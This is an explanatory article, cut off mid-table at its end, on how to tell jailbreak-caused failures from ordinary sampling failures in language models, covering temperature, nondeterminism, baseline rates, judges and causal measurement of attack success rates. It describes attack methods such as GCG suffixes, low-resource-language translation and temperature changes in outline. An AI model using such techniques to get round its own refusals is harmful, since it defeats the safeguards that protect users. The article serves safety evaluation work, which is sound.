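# Telling attack-caused failures apart from ordinary failures in sampled AI models

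## How sampled models, attacks and success rates work

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, train them to refuse harmful requests. Testers look for ways around the refusals by rewording a request, adding text to it or changing the model's settings. Researchers call such a deliberate change an attack, or a jailbreak, and usually measure its strength by the attack success rate (ASR), which is how often the model complies. But most models produce their replies partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request and later answer it without any attack. A harmful reply that follows an attack may therefore not have been caused by it.

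In the smallest possible test, a tester sends a harmful request once without the attack and once with it. Suppose the model refuses the first time and complies the second. If the attack raises the chance of a harmful reply from 1% to 90%, this result occurs with probability 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89% of the time. But it can also occur when the attack doesn't work. If the model complies with this request 30% of the time with or without the attack, the result occurs 0.70 × 0.30 = 21% of the time. If the attack backfires and lowers the chance of a harmful reply from 50% to 30%, the result still occurs 0.50 × 0.30 = 15% of the time.

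The pair favors the powerful attack over the useless one by about four to one on these numbers, which is weak evidence. It is even weaker if the tester tries many requests. With a useless attack and a steady 2% chance of failure, 50 requests produce about one such pair on average, and that pair can look convincing by itself. The tester needs to know the chances of failure with and without the attack, and can't learn from a single refusal whether the chance without it was 1% or 30%.

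### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-service agent with four possible next steps, treated as single tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the exponentials of those scores add up to 19.125. The first option contributes 12.182 of that, so its probability is 63.7%. Other temperatures give other probabilities from the same scores:

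| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely option, while a high temperature shifts some of it to less likely ones. The least likely option has a probability of about one in a thousand at the low temperature and about one in thirteen at the high one.

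The software then lays the options end to end between 0 and 1, each as long as its probability, and picks the one where a pseudo-random number lands. At T = 1 in the table, a draw of 0.50 gives "look up the order" and a draw of 0.99 gives "deny the request". Before drawing, many systems discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A discarded token cannot be chosen at that step, which is one reason two testers with different settings can measure different failure rates on the same model.

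The seed is the number that starts the pseudo-random generator. With the same seed, model, text, settings and arithmetic, the draws and the reply repeat, so a tester can replay a run. Fixing the seed fixes the draws but doesn't change the probabilities. Running the attacked and unattacked requests on the same seed doesn't remove luck from the comparison either. The attack changes the text, which changes the probabilities, so the same draw of 0.50 may select a different token.

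Each chosen token joins the text, and the model uses it to compute the next scores, so small differences carry forward. A reply that happens to open with "Sure" will continue differently from one that opens with "Sorry". A prompt's failure probability under given settings is the total probability of all complete replies that break the rule under test. There are too many possible replies to compute this total directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of just 20 tokens. Testers therefore have to estimate the probability by sampling replies and counting failures, and a single reply is only one sample. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that the verdict changed across seeds and temperatures for about a quarter of 876 harmful prompts, with no attack involved.

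Raising the temperature can make a model fail more often on some requests and less often on others. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, and sampled 49 replies to each request under each of 49 combinations of settings. The average chance of failure on a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to produce a failure, while others that had almost never produced one began to do so occasionally.

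### Why temperature zero is not a way out

As T shrinks toward zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token. Setting T = 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software usually handles that setting by always choosing the top token (greedy decoding). Although this removes the random draw, the same prompt often still produces different replies.

The trouble starts in the arithmetic, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ returns 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) returns 0.1. The post also shows that the cause is mostly not the one commonly given, which is that graphics chips run many calculations at once and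 may finish them in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same chip, gave bit-for-bit the same answer every time.

The order of addition can vary because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the chip's software chooses the order partly by how many requests are in the batch. A reply can thus depend on how busy the service was at that moment. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same account and describes how the small rounding differences spread through the model's layers and into later tokens. These differences usually don't change the visible text. But when the top tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one is picked, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out, and the two texts diverge from there.

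The company Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that the standard software finished in 26.

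A tester who reaches a model over the internet cannot install such routines and may not be able to control the settings either. Microsoft warns that identical calls with the same seed can still return different replies, especially when the replies are long. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, support for settings can differ by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and ignores it, so setting it to zero there has no effect.

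Even if greedy decoding (temperature zero) were perfectly repeatable, it wouldn't measure how often a model fails under ordinary sampling, which is what most testers want to know. Greedy decoding follows only one path. If that path ends in a refusal, a thousand runs can all produce refusals even though the model fails on 40% of ordinary samples.

### Counting failures

The unmodified request is the harmful request as first written. An attack changes the text the model reads or the settings it runs under to make it misbehave. Chouldechova and colleagues write a change to the text as a function τ that turns a request P into a new text τ(P). Leaving the request unmodified is the special case in which τ changes nothing. This lets us treat runs with and without an attack the same way, since both need to be sampled and scored.

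The scoring falls to the judge: a person, a simple rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another model. The judge looks at a reply next to the original request and returns 1 for a failure, meaning a reply or action that breaks the rule under test, and 0 otherwise. The baseline failure rate is how often the model fails with no attack and everything else equal. The ASR is the corresponding share under attack, but researchers use the term for two different shares. Some invented counts show the difference. A tester samples ten replies to each of five requests, first without the attack and then with it:

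| Request | Failures in 10 replies, no attack | Failures in 10 replies, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| Share of replies that fail | 5 of 50 (10%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Share of requests with at least one failure | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The baseline failure rate is 10% and the ASR is 32% when counted by replies, and 40% and 80% when counted by requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the count by requests as a common form of ASR. Either count is fine if the tester says which it is. But comparing an ASR counted by requests (80%) with a baseline counted by replies (10%) makes the attack look far stronger than either matched comparison does. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival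 on the old one.

The model failed on request D four times under attack and four times without it, yet all four failures under attack count as successes in an ASR. The attack seems to have added 11 failures overall, nine of them on request A.

Even the 11 might be partly luck. Suppose a model's true failure probability on some request is 20%. A tester who samples ten replies will see no failures in about one test out of nine, and four or more in about one out of eight. Sampling error is the gap between the measured rate and the true rate that arises only because the sample is finite. It tends to shrink as the tester samples more. A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that shows how large this error might be. The usual 95% interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the whole test.

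In real results, the success rate under attack can be too close to the baseline to rule out chance. Nguyen and colleagues tried 50 harmful requests on Vicuna, another older open model. Their Qwen3 judge counted 12 failures with no attack (24%) and 17 under an attack named GCG, which appends a computer-optimized string to the request (34%). By a standard method, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 37% for the first rate and from about 22% to 48% for the second. Each rate lies inside the other's interval, so an attack that adds nothing could easily have produced these counts. On Llama 2, the same attack produced 9 failures in 50 requests, compared with none without the attack, and chance is a much less plausible explanation for that difference.

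However, a narrow interval doesn't guarantee that the rate is correct. If the judge mistakes nonsense for compliance, or if half of the "harmful" requests are harmless, more sampling only estimates the wrong rate more precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about this problem than about sampling error.

### Where the randomness comes in

Chance can affect an ASR through the attack as well as through the model's reply. Many attacks are random searches in which a program tries variants of a request until one works, and a second search may find a different variant or none. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, repeated several such attacks with five seeds. For most combinations of attack, model and judge, the ASR differed by at most 20 percentage points between seeds, but for one group it differed by as much as 50. These figures are rough because the comparison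 used only ten requests, so a single changed result changed the ASR by 10 points.

The judge can add noise of its own when it is a language model that samples its verdicts. Monteuuis and colleagues give an invented example with ten replies, seven of them plainly harmful and three borderline, where the judge labels each borderline reply harmful half of the time. One pass over the replies can return an ASR of 100% and the next pass 70%, though not a word in the replies has changed. In their experiments this wobble vanished when they set the judge's temperature to zero. (A judge can of course be perfectly steady and wrong.)

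A tester can separate these sources of variation by holding all but one fixed. Rescoring the same saved replies shows how much the judge varies. Sampling new replies to a fixed attack text and scoring them with a steady judge shows how much the model varies. Rerunning the whole search adds the variation of the attack. A test with one search, one reply per request and one verdict per reply mixes all three, and no later statistical analysis can separate them.

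Agents act through tools such as web search or a company database. A single different token can make an agent call a different tool, and the same tool may return different results an hour later. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page from changing, and they recommend replaying recorded tool outputs when testing whether a run will repeat. Without replay, the attacked and unattacked runs may differ in more than the attack.

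## How often models fail without an attack

A baseline failure rate is an average over many requests, each with its own chance of failing. If a request fails with probability p and an attack has no effect, the model will still refuse in a run without the attack and then fail in a run with it with probability p(1 − p). That probability is zero for requests that always or never fail, and it peaks at 25% for requests that fail half of the time. Chance can therefore produce this pattern, which looks like a successful attack, only on requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so a tester needs some idea of how common those requests are.

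### Requests with unstable refusals

Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The 876 prompts came from two public collections of harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, and Larsen added no attack to them. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) and five seeds, for 70,080 replies in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labeled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Larsen counted a flip when a prompt's replies did not all get the same label.

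| Model | Prompts that flipped across all 20 replies | Across 5 replies at temperature 0 | Across 5 replies at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The first column of percentages is the highest partly because 20 replies have more chances to disagree than five. Most prompts never flipped, and more than half of those that did had at most four replies out of 20 that differed from the rest. Flips were less common at temperature zero but still happened. At that setting, Qwen 2.5 gave the same text on all five seeds for only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of rounding.

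Larsen also checked how often a single reply gets the same label as the majority of replies, using Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Llama model as the judge. The two agreed for 92.5% of prompts when Larsen pooled the temperatures, 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures slightly overstate how well a single reply matches the majority, because the majority at each temperature comes from only five replies, including the one being tested. Agreement with the majority is also a weak standard for studying attacks. If a model refuses a prompt 12 times and complies 8 times, a single refusal agrees with the majority even though the model fails on that prompt 40% of the time.

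Instability was greatest when it was unclear whether a request was harmful. Of 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared the most common label. The share was 22% for 118 prompts about hacking and zero for 15 prompts about self-harm. One copyright prompt drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. These figures are rough, because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, and the counts for copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to more unstable prompts than the study reports for any one model. Still, a tester whose requests are all about self-harm or weapons can't assume that a quarter of them will flip.

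The judge causes some of the flips. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies at temperature zero, but the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of those prompts. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at that temperature. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. The same check on Llama's replies found only 1 case in 643.

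The flip rate depends more on how partial answers are counted. Averaged over the four models, it is 24.9% when partial answers are a third label, 17.8% when they count as compliance, and 11.4% when they count as refusals. For someone who regards only full compliance as a failure, the relevant rate is therefore 11.4%, or about one prompt in nine. Larsen leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

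### What an average leaves out

Two sets of 100 prompts can both have a baseline failure rate of 5% even if the failures are distributed differently. For example, a model might fail 5% of the time on every prompt in one set, but always fail on 5 prompts in the other and never on the remaining 95.

| Average result with no attack | Every prompt fails 5% of the time | 5 always fail, 95 never do |
|---|---|---|
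| Failures when each prompt runs once | 5 | 5 |
| Prompts that fail on both of two runs | 0.25 | 5 |
| Prompts that refuse on the first run and fail on the second | 4.75 | 0 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in ten runs | 40 | 5 |

If the second run includes a useless attack, the tester will find about five requests in the uniform set that the attack seems to have broken. The tester will find none in the divided set, so even one new failure there would be strong evidence that the attack did something. The 5% average is the same for both sets, so the tester can't use it to tell which situation applies. The last row also shows that repeated sampling alone can look like an attack. By resending unmodified requests, Nguyen and colleagues reached an apparent success rate of 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when Qwen3 was the judge.

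Real models fall between these extremes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent Qwen 2.5 7B the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a benchmark that covers risks named in regulations and company policies. They sampled five replies to each prompt, and then 150 more in a separate run. The share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

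If every prompt had failed 7.5% of the time, about 1,840 of them would have failed at least once in five replies, and practically all of them in 150. If some prompts had always failed and the rest had never failed, both counts would have been about 430. The observed counts suggest a mixture in which nearly three quarters of the prompts fail very rarely or never, some fail often, and several hundred fail occasionally, but too rarely to show up in most sets of five replies. Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model, showed the same pattern at a much lower level. In both runs, 0.63% of its replies were unsafe, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 84 to 290.

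Some prompts that looked clean after five replies were more likely than others to fail later, and their wording helped predict which. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor on the text of the prompts and the results of the five-reply run. In the longer run, Qwen failed at least once on 16.0% of its 4,923 clean prompts, but on 40.8% of the tenth that the predictor ranked as riskiest. Ranking prompts by how closely they resembled ones that had already failed worked almost as well. A tester with a limited budget could use either ranking to decide which prompts need more baseline runs.

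Some of these late failures could be judge errors. The automated judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 replies. With 150 replies per prompt, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in a thousand would produce a false failure on about 14% of prompts. The real rate of false flags was probably lower, at least on Gemma's replies, since only 3.8% of Gemma's clean prompts failed later.

### "Harmful" requests that are harmless

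Sometimes a baseline is high because the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues wrote to compare 17 jailbreak methods, with ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies forbid. Chu's team reported baseline failure rates from 0.31 on Llama 2 7B to 0.52 on Vicuna 7B, and as high as 0.8 to 0.94 in categories such as adult content. But one adult-content prompt is a request for tips on using adult dating apps and another is a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, so a model that answers them has hardly broken a safety rule.

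Chouldechova and colleagues then compared each of the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. That policy forbade political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular groups. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for only 1 prompt, which asks how to target undecided voters with AI-written messages. They considered 7 prompts borderline and 2 clearly harmless.

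Many of the borderline prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as help build an AI system for lobbying, and a model can truthfully say yes without doing any lobbying. Others leave out the details that would make them violations. When Llama 3 was asked for campaign materials suited to different groups, it assumed the campaign was for marketing and asked for details. It refused the one prompt that was clearly a violation.

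The recount covers ten prompts and rests on the critics' own reading of the policy. Between one and eight of the ten test what they should, depending on how one settles the borderline cases. Even if eight do, the other two, a fifth of the category, measure nothing about safety. Chu's team had singled out this category as the one where attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often, more than 80% of the time.

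Harmless prompts in a test set distort the measured effect of an attack as well as the baseline. Suppose half the prompts are harmless and the model always answers them, but without an attack it refuses all the harmful ones. The baseline is then 50%. If an attack gets the model to comply with 40% of the harmful prompts, the attack success rate is 70%. That figure overstates the attack's effect on harmful prompts, which is 40 points, but subtracting the baseline gives only 20 points, half the real effect.

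In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) asked each of the four models they were testing to rate 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks as harmful or harmless, without answering them. Three models rated all 360 harmful, and the fourth rated 359 harmful. The check is weaker than it looks, because a refusal to rate a request also counted as a "harmful" rating, and a model's opinion of what is harmful is not the same as a policy. But it would probably have caught the question about dating apps.

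### Whether a baseline carries over

The evidence is against reusing a baseline from another temperature, system prompt or model version, even though reuse would save money.

The effect of temperature on failure rates varies between studies, even in direction. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Keita Broadwater took 100 samples from a small Gemma model for each prompt and temperature, and found that failures rose steadily with temperature. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports the same pattern, starting from about 5.5% at temperature zero, but the two works describe their tests in nearly the same words and may share data. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average on Llama 2 was flat at all but the highest temperatures. In Larsen's study, full compliance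 was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, even though flips were generally more common there. Larsen suspects that some replies at that setting were too incoherent to be useful.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's request, can change the baseline failure rate about tenfold. Broadwater and Broadwater sampled 25 replies from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 313 harmful requests. Without a safety instruction, 485 of the 7,825 replies were unsafe (6.2%). With a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, 46 were unsafe (0.6%). A different scoring method gave a smaller drop, from 466 to 102.

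Large commercial models show a similar effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran each model through its programming interface (API) with no system prompt, and again on the claude.ai website with the system prompt used there. Subtracting the published rates of harmless replies from 100% gives these failure rates:

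| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest failure rate of the four models without a system prompt and almost the lowest with one. A tester who used the website's baseline of 0.47% and then ran an attack through the bare API could see ten times as many failures even if the attack had no effect.

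The table also shows why an older version's baseline is a poor substitute. Without a system prompt, the failure rate rose from 3.06% for Fable 5 to 5.33% for Fable 5.1, while on the website it hardly changed. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from requests about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades such replies strictly, so another judge might find a smaller gap. Anthropic also revises its test between releases, which changes older models' scores, so even an old baseline for the same model may not be comparable with results from a new test.

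### Baselines on current frontier models

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues, who work with the AI safety organization FAR.AI, measured how often four leading models failed without an attack. They sent each of their 360 requests to each model ten times and counted a request as a failure if any of the ten replies met the criteria of three automated checks for harmful compliance. Claude Fable 5 failed on none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1 each, and Grok 4.5 on 15. Seven of Grok's failures were among 36 radiological and nuclear requests in one of the study's two prompt sets.

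These counts overstate the chance that a single reply fails, because a request counted as a failure if even one of its ten replies was bad. For Grok, that chance is between 0.4% (if each of the 15 failed requests had one bad reply) and 4.2% (if all ten replies to each were bad). However, the automated checks missed about 24% of the harmful replies that people had identified in a validation sample, so the true counts may be somewhat higher.

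Failure rates without an attack varied more in other tests from 2026. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), the Claude models had rates near zero, Qwen3-max had 0.33%, with all its failures in one of six categories, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had 11.67%. The average across the systems in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) was 11.08%. So near-zero rates are common among the strongest models on plainly dangerous requests, but we can't assume that a recent model has one.

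Fable 5's baseline failure rate was zero in the FAR.AI test and about 3% in Anthropic's test without a system prompt. Anthropic covered more topics, graded strictly, and left out the extra safeguards that surround the model in public use. Those safeguards were on in the FAR.AI test, and the API rejected every request to Fable 5 before the model generated any text.

The other three models' APIs also blocked some requests, most often biological ones, and might block a request on one run and let it through on the next. These filters therefore add another source of randomness. If an attack gets a request past Fable 5's filters and the model complies, the tester can say that the attack got past the filters and the model together, but not whether the model alone would have refused the unmodified request, because it never received one in this test.

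## What it means to say that an attack causes failures

An attack's causal effect on a set of requests is the failure rate if every request were attacked minus the failure rate if none were. The model, its other settings, the judge and the number of tries must be the same in both cases.

Statisticians express causal claims with potential outcomes, which are the results that the same unit would have under each condition. Here each unit is a request, numbered i = 1 to n. Let a be 1 if the tester applies the attack and 0 if not. Then Yᵢ(a) is 1 if the model would fail on request i under condition a, and 0 otherwise.

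In the simplest version of the theory, both outcomes are fixed in advance. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) has a patient named Zeus who would die within five days of a heart transplant and would live without one. It also describes a version with chance in it, where Zeus has a 90% chance of dying with the transplant and a 10% chance without. A model that samples its replies fits the version with chance. Write pᵢ(a) for the probability that Yᵢ(a) equals 1. The attack's effect on request i is pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0), and its average effect on the set is

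RD = (1/n) Σᵢ [pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0)] = p̄(1) − p̄(0)

where Σᵢ adds up the effects on all n requests and p̄(a) is the average of the n probabilities under condition a. RD stands for risk difference, "risk" being the medical term for the probability of a bad outcome. In the invented five-request test, 32% of replies failed under attack and 10% without it, so the estimated risk difference is 22 percentage points.

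The definition assumes that "the attack" is one specific procedure. If Zeus would survive a transplant by one surgeon and die after a transplant by another, "the effect of a transplant" on Zeus has no single value. Many attacks have the same problem because they are families of procedures with adjustable settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in two such families, the best single setting failed on some requests where other settings succeeded. A tester therefore has to name the setting or define the effect as an average over a stated range of settings.

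### Risk difference and risk ratio

The same two averages also give a risk ratio, RR = p̄(1) / p̄(0). The two measures can rank a pair of attacks in opposite orders:

| | Failure rate without attack | Failure rate under attack | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| Attack B | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 |

Attack A multiplies the failure rate by five, more than attack B does, but it adds only 40 failures per 1,000 replies, while attack B adds 100. The two measures can rank the attacks differently only when the baselines differ, as they do if the testers used different requests or models. If the baseline is the same for both attacks, the one that produces more failures ranks higher on both measures.

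According to *Causal Inference*, the choice between the difference in risk and the ratio depends on the goal, because the difference gives the number of extra cases and the ratio gives the factor by which the risk has grown. If 3 people in a million fall ill with a treatment and 1 in a million without it, the ratio is 3, though the treatment adds only two cases per million. A company that wants to know how many more harmful replies an attack would produce needs the difference.

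The ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero, as it was for Claude Fable 5 in the FAR.AI test. It also depends on whether one counts failures or refusals. Attack A lowers the refusal rate from 99% to 95%, a ratio of 0.96, and attack B lowers it from 60% to 50%, a ratio of 0.83, so B is the stronger attack when refusals are counted. The risk difference is the same size either way.

The ratio of overall failure rates can differ from the average of the ratios for single requests. If an attack raises one request's failure probability from 1% to 10% and leaves another's at 50%, the ratios are 10 and 1, which average 5.5. But the overall rate rises only from 25.5% to 30%, a ratio of about 1.2. The simplest remedy is to publish the failure rates with and without the attack, so readers can compute whichever measure they need.

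### What testers can do that doctors cannot

Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment, such as one patient both with and without a heart transplant. The statistician Paul Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Doctors instead estimate a treatment's average effect by assigning patients to groups at random and comparing the groups' averages.

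For each request, testers can estimate the probability of failure with the attack, pᵢ(1), and without it, pᵢ(0), by sending the request hundreds of times each way, in a fresh conversation each time. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), an economics study that used a GPT model to simulate survey respondents, concludes that with such models one can always observe the same subject under any treatment.

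A tester can sample many replies with and without an attack, but for any one failure under attack, the tester never sees the reply the model would have given on that occasion without it. Holland gives the example of a light switch. Flicking it seems to reveal its effect at once, but not if the light has already been going on and off by itself. Similarly, a sampled model can fail without an attack. Repeated runs show how much more often it fails under attack, but they can't by themselves settle whether the attack caused a particular failure.

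Even comparing rates depends on two assumptions, which Holland calls temporal stability and causal transience. Temporal stability means that the result doesn't depend on when the test is run. This assumption fails if the company updates the model or its filters between the baseline runs and the attacked ones. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), a study of how polite wording changes the length of replies, avoided this problem by sending both versions of each prompt at the same time. Causal transience means that an earlier run doesn't affect a later one. That is reasonable for separate conversations, but not for an agent that keeps notes or files from its previous run.

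More runs also won't show which part of an attack mattered. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that any edit to a prompt combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording. In medical exam questions, changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, but merely paraphrasing a sentence changed it almost as often, 14.1% of the time. So if a persuasive rewrite of harmful requests raises the failure rate by 20 points, the rewrite caused the increase, but the reason may be the incidental changes in wording rather than the persuasion.

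### When two success rates can be compared

Testing 50 requests a thousand times each would measure an attack's effect on those 50 very precisely, but it would not measure the effect on any other request. People who publish an ASR usually want to claim something about harmful requests in general. Chouldechova and colleagues base their argument on this gap between the requests tested and the requests the claim covers.

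Suppose a new jailbreak has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.65 in a test and an older one has an ASR of 0.40. The new jailbreak had the higher rate in that test, but the claim that it is better also covers requests and replies outside the test. For that claim, each measured rate is only an estimate of the exact quantity the tester wants to know, which is called the estimand. The estimand might be the probability that the model complies with a randomly chosen harmful request under that attack.

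The claim is therefore about the two estimands. If knowing both of them perfectly wouldn't support it, estimates of them can't either. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared when two requirements hold. The estimands must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR must actually measure its estimand, which they call measurement validity.

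Their analogy is a clinical trial with the same numbers, in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one are alive after three years. To apply the result to future patients, doctors must make an inference from the sample. To call the new treatment superior, they must also decide that three-year survival is the right standard, and perhaps weigh side effects and cost. If one figure were for two-year survival instead, a larger trial wouldn't make the two comparable. Jailbreak researchers do make mismatched comparisons like this. For example, one team compared an attack that had 392 tries per request with another that had a single try.

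The analogy is weaker on the outcome itself, because people agree on who has died much more readily than on which replies are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to spell out the estimand in a threat model with three parts, written (s, 𝒟, 𝒞):

- The success criterion s settles which replies count as failures. It is an ideal ruling, such as an expert's reading of a company's policy, and the judge in the test is only a stand-in for it.
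- The goal distribution 𝒟 is the whole population of harmful requests that the claim is about. The test prompts are a sample that should represent it.
- The conditions 𝒞 cover what the attacker has and knows, such as access to the model's inner workings.

The estimand also depends on whether the rate counts requests or replies.

A precise threat model can still be useless. If it defined a failure as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", a judge could apply that rule without error, but the resulting failure rate would not measure safety.

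A comparison can still be invalid when both sides use the same procedure. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse the exact prompts in a public test, but the model still answers 20% of new harmful requests. The test prompts then no longer represent 𝒟. An attack that only rewords them might raise their failure rate from 0% to 20% and look effective, even if the same rewording would have no effect on new requests.

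Comparisons of attack success rates between topics often lack coherence. A higher rate for adult content than for crime may mean only that the adult prompts were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving one class a beginner's exam and another a graduate-level one.

In these terms, the causal effect of an attack is the difference between two estimands that share s, 𝒟 and 𝒞 and differ only in whether the attack is applied. The estimands are comparable by construction, but the tester still has to check that the prompts are representative and that the judge is about equally accurate on attacked and unattacked replies. A measured difference can also arise by chance, and Chouldechova and colleagues treat a significance test as the minimum.

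### Hard cases

Some attacks change what the request means. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into four less widely used languages, translated the replies back into English and kept the highest-scoring reply for each request. On Vicuna, the Qwen3 judge counted 3 failures in 50 requests (6%), compared with 12 in 50 (24%) for the unmodified requests. The estimated effect is −18 percentage points, even though the attack used four attempts per request and the baseline used one.

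This may be because the model often translated the request instead of answering it. The researchers read one reply per request, selected by an automated scorer, and 31 of the 50 were translations. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases counted these translations as failures and measured a rise in the failure rate from 30% to 100% under the attack. The attack's effect is therefore +70 percentage points if a failure is any reply without a refusal, and −18 if a failure is a useful answer to the harmful request. The second definition is closer to what most people mean by a jailbreak.

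This is why the judge scores each reply against the original request. A model that gives a harmless answer to a softened version of the request hasn't failed. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a check in which a language model reads the reply and reconstructs the question it answers. If the reconstruction doesn't match the original request, the attack has probably changed the question. The method needs a safeguard against refusals that repeat the request, because the model can reconstruct the request perfectly from a reply that doesn't answer it.

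An attack that changes only the temperature raises a different difficulty, because the treatment is now one of the settings that should stay fixed. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Suppose a request fails 30% of the time at temperature 1.5, 25% at 1.0 and never at zero. Raising the temperature to 1.5 then has an effect of 5 percentage points if it started at 1.0, or 30 if it started at zero. The natural comparison is with the setting that ordinary users get. If users can't change the temperature, 𝒞 rules the attack out.

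Temperature can also make some requests fail more often and others less often, as it did on Llama 2, and the average then hides these opposite effects. *Causal Inference* gives an extreme example with 20 members of Zeus's family. Ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten would die if nobody did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would kill six people who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die.

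Here is a similar case for an attack:

| | Failure rate without attack | Failure rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 requests of type 1 | 10% | 50% |
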